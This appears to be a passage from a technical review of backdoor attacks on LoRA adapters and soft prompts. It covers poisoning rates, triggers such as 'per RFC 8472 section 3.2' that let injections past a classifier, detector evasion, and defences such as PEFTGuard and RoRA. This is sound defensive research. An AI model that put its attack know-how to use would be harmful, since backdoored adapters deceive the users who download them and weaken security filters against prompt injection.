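It is also unclear whether the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training set. The OPT experiments always used 6,920 training examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. Liu and colleagues kept the share at 10% while the number ranged from about 40 to 140, but the task also changed. ProAttack's six poisoned examples come from tests with very little training data, where six may be a large share.

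Whether ASR depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters a lot to users with large datasets. If 1,500 poisoned examples give the rare word an ASR of about 55% under LoRA regardless of dataset size, an attacker would have to alter only 1.5% of a dataset with 100,000 examples. If ASR depends on the share, the attacker would have to alter almost 22,000. Researchers could test this by keeping the poisoned examples the same and adding more clean ones, with the number of training steps held constant in one set of runs and allowed to grow in another.

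## Backdoored adapters shared for download

An attacker who trains the adapter doesn't have to hide poisoned examples in someone else's data, and can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before publishing. Low rates, such as LoRA's 15.51% for OPT, are weak evidence about this situation, because an attacker who got one could change a setting and train again.

The meaning of ASR depends on how the user uses the downloaded adapter. If the user loads it unchanged, the attacker has already tested the same model, and ASR measures how well the attacker's training worked. If the user merges it with other adapters, the relevant ASR is that of the combined model. If the user trains it further on clean data, ASR after that training measures how much of the backdoor survived.

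The attacker can also train several adapters and publish the best one. Its attack success rate overstates what a typical run achieves, but it is the right figure for someone who downloads that adapter.

### Poisoned soft prompts

*PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack in which the attacker publishes a soft prompt, the set of input vectors that prompt tuning trains. The user loads it into a clean model without further training. The researchers used prompts of 20 vectors with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a model that generates text. Each vector has 768 numbers, so a prompt has 15,360 trained parameters.

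Each poisoned example is a text from outside the target class with the rare word "cf" added at the front and its label changed to the target. These examples were added to the clean data at a ratio of one to ten, or about 6,060 poisoned examples for the version of SST-2 used. The table shows ASR in percent, first with a clean prompt and then with the poisoned one. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another.

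| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.51 → 100 | 6.54 → 100 | 9.34 → 100 |
| IMDB | 10.01 → 99.97 | 4.40 → 99.44 | 6.42 → 99.98 |
| OffensEval | 3.22 → 99.19 | 4.67 → 99.35 | 9.51 → 100 |
| Enron | 3.53 → 100 | 3.53 → 100 | 3.80 → 100 |
| QNLI | 29.97 → 100 | 12.21 → 99.92 | 10.10 → 100 |
| RTE | 35.61 → 100 | 43.83 → 99.31 | 23.29 → 100 |

Du and colleagues measured the clean-model baseline, which makes these figures easier to interpret than most. On the first four datasets, the poisoned prompt raised ASR by at least 89 percentage points. On RTE with RoBERTa, it raised ASR by only about 55 points, because the model with a clean prompt already gave many triggered texts the target label.

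Clean accuracy usually changed by about a point or less, but T5's fell from 92.53% to 81.36% on QNLI and from 76.53% to 70.76% on RTE. A user who knew what accuracy to expect from T5 might notice the drop.

A backdoor therefore fits into about 15,000 parameters, so a prompt's small size doesn't protect a user from an attacker who controls its training. Prompt tuning learned a backdoor much less well in the OPT experiments, which kept the labels correct and used a different trigger and model.

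### Training a downloaded adapter further

In 2023, Naibin Gu and colleagues found that continued training by the user can remove a backdoor from a PEFT module. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, measured a similar effect in Llama-2 7B. They used LoRA and IMDB reviews to plant a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence, then trained the model on 5,000 clean reviews. ASR fell from 100% to 9.80%, about 5 points above the 4.60% measured without an attack. Clean accuracy also fell, from 96.88% to 93.92%.

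This is compatible with the survival of backdoors in poisoned base models, where ASR falls less under PEFT than under full fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues found. The two situations differ in where the backdoor is:

- poisoned base model: W* + sBA
- poisoned adapter: W + sB\*A\*

The asterisk marks the weights that contain the backdoor. Training a poisoned adapter starts from B* and A* and can overwrite them directly, whereas in a poisoned base model W* stays frozen and the new matrices B and A would have to counteract the backdoor.

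The same reasoning suggests that the order of steps matters. A user could add a downloaded adapter to the base model's weights and then train a new LoRA adapter on top. The backdoor would then be in frozen weights and would probably survive about as well as one in a poisoned base model.

A backdoor can survive even when the user trains the weights that contain it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker the user's data, full fine-tuning left one of LLaMA's backdoors almost intact. The result from Sun and colleagues covers one trigger, one dataset and one model. They don't say whether the clean training updated only the adapter or the whole model, but either kind of training could change the weights that held the backdoor.

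### Merging adapters

Merging can mean adding one adapter to the base model, which changes neither the model's calculations nor, apart from rounding, its ASR. It can also mean combining several adapters:

W′ = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each adapter. If the first adapter contains a backdoor and the user averages the two, c₁ is half its usual value. ASR does not necessarily fall by half, because the classifier changes its prediction only when a different label has the highest score. The second adapter may also strengthen or counteract the trigger's effect.

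Sun and colleagues cite two 2024 studies on merging. Hongyi Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can easily spread a backdoor by combining a backdoored adapter with harmless ones. Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues found that merging whole models often weakens a backdoor. The results may differ as much because of who does the merging as because of what they merge. An attacker can choose the merging constants and test the result before publishing it, while a user chooses the constants for other reasons and doesn't know the trigger.

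*PEFTGuard* also tests mixing the backdoored weights with those of the clean pre-trained model and then training on clean data. This lowered ASR to 7.20% and kept clean accuracy at 96.12%, both slightly better than with clean training alone. The result doesn't show how much the mixing would achieve without the training.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* describes an attack that includes merging. The attacker takes a clean adapter from a public site and produces a backdoored version that performs the same task, without needing the original training data. The researchers call this attack CBA, but it is not the CBA in Liu and colleagues' ELBA-Bench experiments.

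They tested it on six public adapters, including one text classifier. They describe its ASR as comparable to that of earlier attacks and say it preserved performance on the original tasks. The 50–70% reduction in false triggers applies to four of the six: the classifier, a chatbot, a medical question-answering model and one that masks personal information.

The attacker can change the balance between ASR and false triggers after training. A second version of the attack accepts more false triggers and had the highest ASR in the comparison, but it is easier to notice. One attack can therefore produce adapters with quite different success rates.

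### The PADBench collection

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, to test whether a detector could tell backdoored adapters from harmless ones. For each adapter, they drew a random part of a dataset, either poisoned it or left it clean, and fine-tuned a model on it. Their list adds up to 7,400 backdoored and 5,900 harmless adapters.

Only 3,000 of these adapters are text classifiers. They sort IMDB reviews by sentiment or AG News articles by topic, and all use LoRA with rank 256. The other adapters mostly follow instructions or answer questions, and some work with images. Sun and colleagues used four other PEFT methods, but only for models that give toxic answers when triggered. These methods were QLoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ (which trains LoRA's two matrices at different learning rates) and AdaLoRA (which adjusts the rank during training).

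The poisoning rate was 5%, and the target labels were "positive" for IMDB and "World" for AG News. Harmless adapters had a clean accuracy of 97.0% on IMDB and 94.0% on AG News with Llama-2, and 95.5% with RoBERTa. The table gives the classifiers' results in percent, and its last column shows how often the researchers' detector, PEFTGuard, classified adapters correctly.

| Model and dataset | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Detection accuracy |
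|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, IMDB | Rare word | 94.3 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Llama-2 7B, IMDB | Fixed sentence | 99.8 | 97.0 | 99.33 |
| Llama-2 7B, IMDB | Sentence structure | 98.7 | 96.9 | 99.00 |
| Llama-2 7B, IMDB | Biblical style | 94.9 | 96.0 | 99.67 |
| Llama-2 7B, AG News | Rare word | 94.8 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Llama-2 7B, AG News | Fixed sentence | 96.9 | 93.8 | 98.33 |
| Llama-2 7B, AG News | Sentence structure | 98.6 | 94.0 | 99.33 |
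| Llama-2 7B, AG News | Biblical style | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 |
| RoBERTa-base, IMDB | Fixed sentence | 100 | 95.0 | 98.33 |

Each attack success rate is an average over 250 separately trained adapters, so it is much less likely to reflect a lucky run than the single-run results in many other experiments. However, the average doesn't show how much the adapters differ.

LoRA learned these backdoors far better than in the OPT experiments, even though the poisoning rate was about a third as high. The most obvious difference is the rank, since rank 256 trains 32 times as many parameters as rank 8. The model is also larger. These attacks normally change the labels of the poisoned examples too, though Sun and colleagues don't state that they did so.

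The success rates for the biblical style may overstate the backdoor's effect. If a clean Llama-2 gave the target label to as many restyled AG News articles as Shen and colleagues' clean BERT did, the backdoor would account for less than 10 points of the 92.7%. For the fixed sentence on IMDB, the baseline is only 4.60%, so the backdoor accounts for about 95 points.

### Detecting a backdoor from the weights

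PEFTGuard is a neural network that classifies an adapter as backdoored or harmless from its weights. For a LoRA adapter, it multiplies each pair of low-rank matrices to get the full updates to two attention matrices in every layer of the language model. For Llama-2 7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. One layer of the detector compresses these matrices, and the following layers classify the adapter. The detector doesn't need any text or a guess at the trigger, and it doesn't run the language model.

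Sun and colleagues trained a separate detector for each group of adapters, using 80% of the group for training and 20% for testing. They trained each one three times and averaged the results. A typical group has 500 adapters, so only 100 are used for testing, and a detector with 100% accuracy could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Four earlier detectors had accuracies of 50%, 50%, 76% and 88% on the RoBERTa adapters, compared with 99% for PEFTGuard at its best.

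The detector seems to pick up traces of poisoned training, whether or not the backdoor works. The AdaLoRA adapters had an average ASR of only 11.2%, but a detector trained on such adapters identified all of them correctly. The researchers want this sensitivity because even an occasional toxic answer can do harm. But if a text classifier's ASR is no higher than the clean-model baseline, flagging it would in practice be a false alarm.

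Detection was much worse for triggers missing from the detector's training data. The next table shows detection accuracy in percent on AG News adapters, where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector trained on | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.33 | 98.33 | 54.33 | 64.33 |
| Sentence structure | 56.67 | 61.33 | 99.33 | 95.33 |
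| Biblical style | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100 |

Some of these failures come from the cutoff between "harmless" and "backdoored". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The detector trained on the fixed sentence and tested on the biblical style had an AUC of 0.965, so it ranked the adapters well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. A defender who has never seen the new attack can't easily tell where to move the cutoff.

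To improve this, the researchers trained detectors on three of the attacks together, using a method that groups similar adapters, and averaged the weights of three such detectors. Accuracy on the fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95%. However, this "unknown" attack still shared its base model, dataset and target label with the known ones, so a test that changed all three would be harder.

Sun and colleagues tested other kinds of transfer on instruction-following adapters, with mixed results. A detector trained on LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but 50% accurate on AdaLoRA. One trained at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at all the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2,048. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector.

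The tests also used about equal numbers of harmless and backdoored adapters, a mix that is unlikely on a public site. Suppose 10 of 10,000 published adapters contain a backdoor, and a detector finds all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 110 adapters, 100 of them harmless.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it by adjusting the adapter's weights. Sun and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data. They conclude that evasion considerably reduces the model's performance, but with one type of adjustment, every adapter evaded detection and clean accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 96.9%.

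ASR fell in that test to an average of 45.5%, but with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. If this is the spread between adapters, a deviation that large means that nearly all of them had an ASR close to 0% or 100%. Almost half would then have kept a working backdoor while passing as harmless, and an attacker who tests adapters before publishing could pick one of those.

### How few poisoned examples an adapter needs

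PADBench uses a single poisoning rate, so it can't show how little poisoned data a backdoor needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) varied the number of poisoned examples while keeping 546 clean ones. The adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter that labels prompts as benign or as injections, which are texts written to make a language model disregard its instructions. The target label was "benign", so a successful backdoor lets injections through the filter.

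The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and was placed before the prompt. Lelle used LoRA with a rank of 16 and added copies of injections that had the trigger and a changed label. The table shows the average ASR in percent over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, for this model and the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
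|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 6.1 (5.5) |
| 5 | – | 25.6 (24.7) |
| 7 | – | 66.1 (11.1) |
| 10 | – | 85.0 (9.8) |
| 15 | 31.1 (8.6) | 96.1 (4.4) |
| 19 | 56.1 (5.5) | – |
| 20 | 72.8 (17.1) | – |
| 22 | 68.9 (21.7) | – |
| 23 | 91.7 (2.4) | – |
| 24 | 93.9 (6.4) | – |

In single runs with the smaller model, ASR was at most 1.7% with up to 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. The smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, to reach an average ASR above 90%, while the larger model needed no more than 15, or 2.7%. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% in the runs with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, compared with 95.7% for an adapter trained without any.

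Between these extremes, ASR varied widely from run to run. With five poisoned examples, the three runs of the 7B model had ASRs of 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3%. Lelle's list of main findings gives the 58% figure. That is a fair estimate for an attacker who trains three adapters and publishes the best one, but a single attempt would average about 26%.

Lelle attributes the variation to which injections the attacker happens to poison. The experiment can't establish this, because each seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. ASR is also fairly coarse because it covers only 60 injections. One prompt changes it by 1.7 points, and an attack with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of almost 5%. An answer that contained neither label counted as a successful attack.

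As in the OPT experiments, a higher rank raised ASR. With 25 poisoned examples, average ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With the same number of poisoned examples at rank 16, a longer trigger made of ordinary English words gave an average ASR of 79.4%.

### Inputs that activate the backdoor by accident

Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the injections to find out what the filter had learned to recognise. With 50 poisoned examples, ASR was 100% for the original trigger, 96% for references to sections of other RFCs, and 90% for RFC references without a section number. Similar references to other standards, such as ISO 27001, had an ASR of 17%, and random rare phrases had 3%. A clean adapter labelled none of these texts benign.

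The filter had evidently learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical references in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, but the term fits loosely, because ASR was still 100% when the trigger was written in lower case, which changes its tokens. The backdoor was more specific at lower poisoning levels. With 20 examples, ASR was 53% for the original trigger and 26% for the other RFC references.

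Llama 3.2 1B, another base model, learned something different from the same trigger. It reacted to the word "per", and almost any phrase that began with it in lower case activated the backdoor. The average ASR was 90% for these phrases and 5% for phrases that began differently. Many ordinary prompts could begin with "per", so this backdoor would be easier to set off by accident.

This breadth helps a defender who tries likely phrases. Lelle's behavioural detector prepends about 20 phrases to known injections and calculates ASR for each. A high average, or one phrase far above the average, suggests a backdoor. In a test on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, it separated the groups perfectly when the phrases included some RFC reference. Without such a reference, it found 83% or 87% of the poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic, at a cutoff that flagged no clean ones.

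With the longer trigger made of ordinary words, no other type of phrase activated the backdoor, and the search for one unusually effective phrase failed completely. The method also assumes that the defender can guess the target label, which is reasonable for a security filter, where an attacker would want "benign", but less so for a news classifier with many topics.

Lelle also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, using a statistic that measures how much the size of the LoRA correction varies between the model's matrices. It separated the same 34 adapters perfectly, but by a small margin. The highest score among the clean adapters was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the lowest among the poisoned ones was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴.

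Four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable cutoff for either method. A fifth from the same training setup would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. All four were also trained on the same task with the same settings, and a harmless adapter trained for longer or on other data might score even higher.

The weight statistic did not carry over to other models. Its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65 for the 7B model and 0.56 for Llama. The cutoff for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The behavioural cutoff for the smaller Qwen model worked on the 7B version, though Lelle tested it there on only one clean adapter. PEFTGuard was less affected by changes of rank, perhaps because it learns from the full corrections instead of comparing a single number with a cutoff.

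### Evidence from public hubs

Public hubs, where people share models and adapters, give attackers plenty of opportunity. Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports over 3,000 LoRA adapters for the Llama models alone. Lelle says such hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters but gives no source.

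Users often have little information for judging an adapter. The causal-guided study reports that about 89% of the adapters it surveyed either came without their training data or were trained directly on public datasets. Because this figure includes adapters trained on public datasets, which anyone can inspect, it doesn't show that 89% of adapters have secret training data. Even when a publisher names a dataset, the user usually can't verify that the adapter was trained only on that dataset.

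These numbers don't measure how many published adapters contain a backdoor. The success rates in *PPT*, PADBench and Lelle's experiments all come from backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. Sun and colleagues call their attack scenario quite common in the real world, but they cite the amount of sharing and downloading as evidence, not a case in which someone used a backdoored adapter against its users.

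Reports of malicious models on hubs can refer to harmful program code in the model file rather than a learned backdoor. Some file formats allow such code, which runs when the user loads the file and could steal passwords or install other software. A security scanner can search for this code, but that search cannot detect a learned backdoor, which consists only of weight values and works just as well in a format that stores only numbers.

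A count of backdoored adapters could also overstate the number of malicious uploads, because researchers openly publish backdoored models and data for others to study. PADBench alone would add 7,400 adapters to such a count, and two of the datasets it uses were already on Hugging Face under names that include "toxic-backdoors".

A search for real cases could easily miss them. A spam message that gets through a backdoored filter looks like any other mistake, and someone who noticed it would still have to connect it to a phrase in the text and then to the adapter. Scans of public hubs don't cover adapters shared privately, and publishers can delete a file after people have downloaded it. Once a user has merged an adapter into the base model's weights, there may be no separate file left to examine.

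## Theories of why small updates keep or resist a backdoor

The simplest explanation of these experiments is that PEFT trains too few parameters to change a model much. Zhao and colleagues use it to explain why backdoors in a poisoned base model survive clean training, since a small update may not remove the link between trigger and label. They also use it to explain why LoRA has trouble forming that link when the training data is poisoned. If they are right in both cases, the 99.70% ASR for a poisoned BERT and the 15.51% ASR for a clean OPT model trained on poisoned data have the same cause.

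### Counting trained parameters

P-tuning v2 trains more parameters than v1, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether training more parameters removes more of a backdoor. On SST-2 with substitute data, average ASR was lower with v2 than with v1, by about 32 points for RoBERTa but only about 4 for BERT. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of layers and the same vector length, so v2 adds about the same number of parameters to both. The number of parameters therefore can't explain why v2 lowered ASR so much more for RoBERTa.

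The two versions differ in more than size, since v2 acts inside every layer and trains a new classification head. Changing the number of prompt vectors better isolates the effect of size, and Zhao and colleagues found that it made little difference.

LoRA and P-tuning v2 can train the same number of parameters. In RoBERTa-large, rank-8 LoRA on two attention matrices in each of the 24 layers trains 786,432 parameters, as does P-tuning v2 with two sets of 16 prompt vectors in each layer. If the experiments used settings close to these, parameter count would not explain why RoBERTa's rare-word backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.74% after LoRA and 43.78% after P-tuning v2.

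A related explanation for poisoned data is spare capacity. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) describes a backdoor as learned with capacity the model doesn't need for its task, which PEFT partly prevents by leaving less of that capacity. According to the paper, this protection needs carefully chosen settings for each attack and works poorly against triggers such as sentence structures. That fits the OPT results, where LoRA at the same rank learned the structural trigger far better than the rare word. The number of trained parameters can't explain that difference, because it was the same for both triggers. A working backdoor can also fit in very few parameters, as in Du and colleagues' poisoned soft prompts, which had only 15,360.

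Which weights are updated may matter more than how many. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that freezing a single MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, made a 355-million-parameter model trained on poisoned data significantly more resistant to the backdoor. The paper suggests, but does not test, that LoRA should resist backdoors better than regular fine-tuning if it adapts only the attention matrices, which leaves every MLP frozen.

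### A threshold for the size of the update

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA leaves a backdoor in a poisoned base model more because its update is too weak compared with the frozen weights and points in unhelpful directions than because the update has low rank. They derive a threshold for a simplified, single-matrix classifier.

This matrix, W_pre, turns a text's representation x, a vector of length 1, into a score for each label. It contains the backdoor and stays frozen. LoRA adds sΔW, where ΔW = BA and s is the scaling factor α/r. For a text with true label y and a target label t, the margin is the score for y minus the score for t:

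M(x) = c · (W_pre + sΔW)x

Here c is a vector with 1 in the position of y, −1 in the position of t and 0 elsewhere, and ‖c‖ is its length. Let x′ be the same text with the trigger. If M(x′) is negative, the target label scores higher than the true one, and if it is positive, the attack has failed.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ_pre | Largest singular value of W_pre, which is the most that W_pre can lengthen any vector |
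| σ_Δ | Largest singular value of ΔW |
| ρ_bd | How strongly W_pre pushes the triggered text towards the target label, as a share of its largest possible push, ‖c‖σ_pre |
| ρ_cl | How strongly ΔW pushes the clean text towards its true label, as a share of its largest possible push, ‖c‖σ_Δ |
| ρ_tr | The most that adding the trigger can change ΔW's push, on the same scale as ρ_cl |
| ρ_eff | ρ_cl − ρ_tr, the push towards the true label that is certain to remain when the trigger is present |

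The margin of the triggered text is the sum of a frozen part and a trained part. The frozen part is −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre. The trained part is at least sρ_eff‖c‖σ_Δ, because ΔWx′ equals ΔWx + ΔW(x′ − x), where the first term contributes at least ρ_cl and the second takes away at most ρ_tr. Together,

M(x′) ≥ ‖c‖(sρ_effσ_Δ − ρ_bdσ_pre)

If ρ_eff is positive, the right-hand side is positive whenever s is greater than

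s\* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Suppose the backdoor has half its greatest possible strength (ρ_bd = 0.5), ρ_eff is 0.25, and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ. Then s\* = (0.5/0.25) × 20 = 40. Luong and Chen set α to 16 and used a rank of 8 for BERT and RoBERTa and 16 for LLaMA, so their LoRA scale is only 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA.

### A gap in the proof

The stated assumptions don't quite support this threshold. Assumption A1 says that the frozen weights push the triggered text towards the target label by at least ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre, but the proof in the appendix relies on the reverse inequality, that they push it by at most that much.

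A backdoor stronger than ρ_bd satisfies A1 but can survive above the threshold. In the example, suppose its actual strength for some text is 0.8. At s = 41, the frozen weights contribute 0.8 × 20 = 16 toward the target label, and the update is guaranteed to contribute only 41 × 0.25 = 10.25 against it, both in units of ‖c‖σ_Δ. The model can therefore still predict the target label.

The result is correct if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength or an upper limit on it. Someone who has only A1 must assume the worst case, ρ_bd = 1, since W_pre can't push a text of length 1 any harder than that. This doubles the threshold in the example to 80.

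A1 as printed does give a limit in the other direction, though Luong and Chen don't mention it. The update can push the triggered text towards its true label by at most s‖c‖σ_Δ, so the backdoor must survive if s is less than ρ_bd × σ_pre/σ_Δ. That threshold is 10 in the example, well above the usual scale of 2. The error affects how much scaling guarantees success, but the argument that ordinary LoRA is too weak still holds, at least for a single matrix and a ratio this large.

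An update above the threshold would outweigh the backdoor but leave it in W_pre, an effect that Luong and Chen call task dominance. To cancel the backdoor directly, training would have to find the directions in which the trigger acts, and clean data gives little information about them.

### Singular values and rescaled updates

Luong and Chen found that the singular values of the update (σ_Δ) were far smaller than those of the pretrained weights (σ_pre) in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa. This agrees with the theory, but they did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only slightly too, yet it weakened some backdoors much more than LoRA did. If its updates also have small singular values, the size of the update can't explain the difference between the two methods.

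They also found that the strongest direction of the LoRA update had a low but non-zero cosine similarity with the 32 strongest directions of the original weight matrix, and they suggest that these may include directions in which the trigger acts. Some similarity would occur by chance, since in 1,024 dimensions the highest cosine similarity between a random direction and 32 mutually perpendicular ones is about 0.07.

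The third part of the argument concerns ρ_cl. Poisoned models often do the user's task fairly well before the user trains them, so LoRA has little left to learn and its update pushes only weakly towards the true labels. LLaMA doesn't fit this pattern, because it started at about chance on SST-2 and still had an ASR of 100% after LoRA.

The most direct test was to multiply LLaMA's finished LoRA update by an increasing factor, s. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only at large values of s, as expected if there is a threshold. At s = 128, clean accuracy also fell.

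The simplified classifier does not account for that loss of accuracy. Under its assumptions, a larger s can only increase the margin of clean texts outside the target class. The assumptions do not restrict how an update affects texts that already have the target label, so an update that pushed every text away from that label would satisfy them. Real models also have many layers with non-linear steps between them, and Luong and Chen acknowledge that their analysis is mostly linear.

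### RoRA

Luong and Chen designed RoRA, short for Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation, to get LoRA past the threshold. It makes three changes:

- During training, it randomly drops part of the frozen weights' contribution, usually 10%, so that the update has to learn more of the clean task. This should raise ρ_cl.
- It adds a penalty when the update points in the same directions as the original weights. This should lower ρ_tr.
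- After training, it sets s = σ_pre/σ_Δ in the top three layers, so that the update is as strong as the original weights.

The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions of W_pre. If U and V contain all the directions of a square matrix, the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which shrinks the update without favouring any direction. The penalty works as described only if U and V are limited to the strongest directions.

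The rescaling rule also assumes that ρ_eff is greater than ρ_bd, since otherwise it does not exceed the threshold. Luong and Chen justify this by saying that RoRA's training brings ρ_eff close to 1. In the worked example, the rule would give s = 20, half of what is needed.

RoRA nevertheless reduced ASR a great deal. The table shows ASR in percent with LoRA and then with RoRA.

| Trigger | Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
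|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | SST-2 | 99.70 → 7.48 | 99.74 → 6.49 | 100 → 2.31 |
| BadNet | CR | 92.58 → 2.70 | 99.93 → 7.28 | 100 → 4.37 |
| BadNet | CoLA | 100 → 4.85 | 100 → 5.69 | 100 → 30.24 |
| InSent | SST-2 | 100 → 10.45 | 87.09 → 17.05 | 100 → 11.88 |
| InSent | CR | 84.20 → 1.46 | 98.82 → 4.78 | 100 → 10.19 |

With RoRA, BERT's ASR on SST-2 was 7.48%, about what Shen and colleagues measured for a clean BERT, so hardly any of that backdoor was still active. Clean accuracy was 92.46%, slightly higher than with LoRA. RoRA did much worse against the inserted sentence on CoLA, where ASR was 60.06% for BERT and 74.90% for RoBERTa. Part of that ASR may come from the models correctly classifying sentences that the trigger made ungrammatical.

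The size of the improvement is uncertain because the LoRA figures were copied from 2024 results, while the RoRA figures are the best of several runs on newly poisoned models. But RoRA trains the same two small matrices as LoRA, so its results are strong evidence that the number of trained parameters doesn't explain everything. On RoBERTa, RoRA's ASR stayed low at ordinary ranks and rose slightly at rank 64.

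It is less clear that RoRA works by crossing the threshold. The next table shows ASR on SST-2 with only some of its changes.

| Model and trigger | LoRA | Dropping only | Penalty only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, BadNet | 99.74 | 10.34 | 13.42 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | 87.09 | 65.68 | 93.84 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | 100 | 22.99 | 77.45 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, InSent | 100 | 12.76 | 98.35 | 11.88 |

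Randomly dropping part of the frozen contribution, without any rescaling, accounted for most of the reduction in attack success in three of the four cases. The penalty barely reduced attack success when the trigger was an inserted sentence. The table has no row for the first two changes without rescaling, so it doesn't show how much rescaling adds. Measuring s\* before and after RoRA's training, on a model with a known trigger, would test the explanation much more directly.

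RoRA's results also depend on its settings. For LLaMA, dropping only 5% of the frozen contribution gave an ASR of 54.13%, while dropping 30% reduced clean accuracy to 88.63%. For RoBERTa, training with α = 128 (s = 16) gave an ASR of 69.2%, although increasing the scale after training lowers ASR. The threshold applies only to scaling after training, because a model trained with a different scale learns a different ΔW.

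### What the neural tangent kernel measures

Liang and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which a user trains a clean model on poisoned data. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one text changes a model's output for another:

K(x, z) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(z)

F(x) is the model's output for text x, and the gradient ∇F(x) lists how much that output changes with each trained parameter. A training step on text z changes the output for x a lot if K(x, z) is large, while a small step has no effect on that output if K(x, z) is zero.

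The kernel normally changes during training, but in a network with infinitely wide layers it stays constant, so its initial value describes the whole of training. Liang and colleagues rely on this result to compare a fully fine-tuned network with an otherwise identical one that uses LoRA in a single layer.

Let a(x) be the vector of n numbers that this layer receives for text x. Under full fine-tuning, the layer's own weights contribute a(x) · a(z) to the kernel. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, so a small change to A has no effect on the output and only B contributes. B receives Aa(x) instead of a(x), which makes the contribution a(x)ᵀAᵀAa(z). The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore

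a(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)a(z)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

A has r rows, so AᵀA has at most r non-zero eigenvalues. If the entries of A are random with mean zero and variance v, these eigenvalues average nv. The usual LoRA software sets v to 1/(3n), so they are about 1/3. Subtracting I lowers every eigenvalue by 1, which leaves r of them near −2/3 and the other n − r at −1. AᵀA − I is therefore negative semi-definite, which means that multiplying it by the same vector on both sides never gives a positive number. So for any text compared with itself, the LoRA kernel is no larger than the full fine-tuning kernel.

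The theorem as printed gives the wrong eigenvalues for AᵀA − I. It lists r eigenvalues equal to nv and the rest as zero, but those are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and a matrix with them would not be negative semi-definite. The appendix proof starts with AᵀA and subtracts I at the end, so the conclusion still holds. However, the proof treats all the non-zero eigenvalues as equal, which is a good approximation only when r is much smaller than n.

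Leaving out the LoRA scale s is a more serious problem. With s included, the LoRA contribution becomes s²a(x)ᵀAᵀAa(z). Liang and colleagues used α = 16 and a rank of 8, so s² is 4, and the non-zero eigenvalues rise from 1/3 to 4/3. Subtracting I leaves r eigenvalues of about +1/3, so the matrix is no longer negative semi-definite. LoRA's kernel would still be much smaller for typical texts, because most of a(x) lies outside those eight directions, but not for every possible text.

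### From the kernel to resistance against backdoors

Liang and colleagues then connect the kernel to Fisher information, which here summarises how strongly the training data can move the model's parameters. A smaller kernel gives the Fisher information matrix smaller eigenvalues, which lowers two measures calculated from them. They describe this as a smoother geometry and infer that LoRA has less room to learn a trigger.

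An intuitive argument about gradients, not a proof, suggests that LoRA makes backdoors harder to plant. An attacker wants the gradients for a clean text and its triggered version to be nearly perpendicular, so that the model can learn the trigger without disturbing its ordinary behaviour. LoRA updates the model in fewer directions, which makes it harder to keep the two gradients nearly perpendicular.

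In untargeted poisoning, the attacker gives some training texts wrong labels and, unlike in a backdoor attack, wants their gradients to line up with those of clean texts. Liang and colleagues therefore predict that LoRA's resistance to backdoors comes with greater vulnerability to wrong labels. They add that this vulnerability may not be noticeable if the model is far larger than the task requires.

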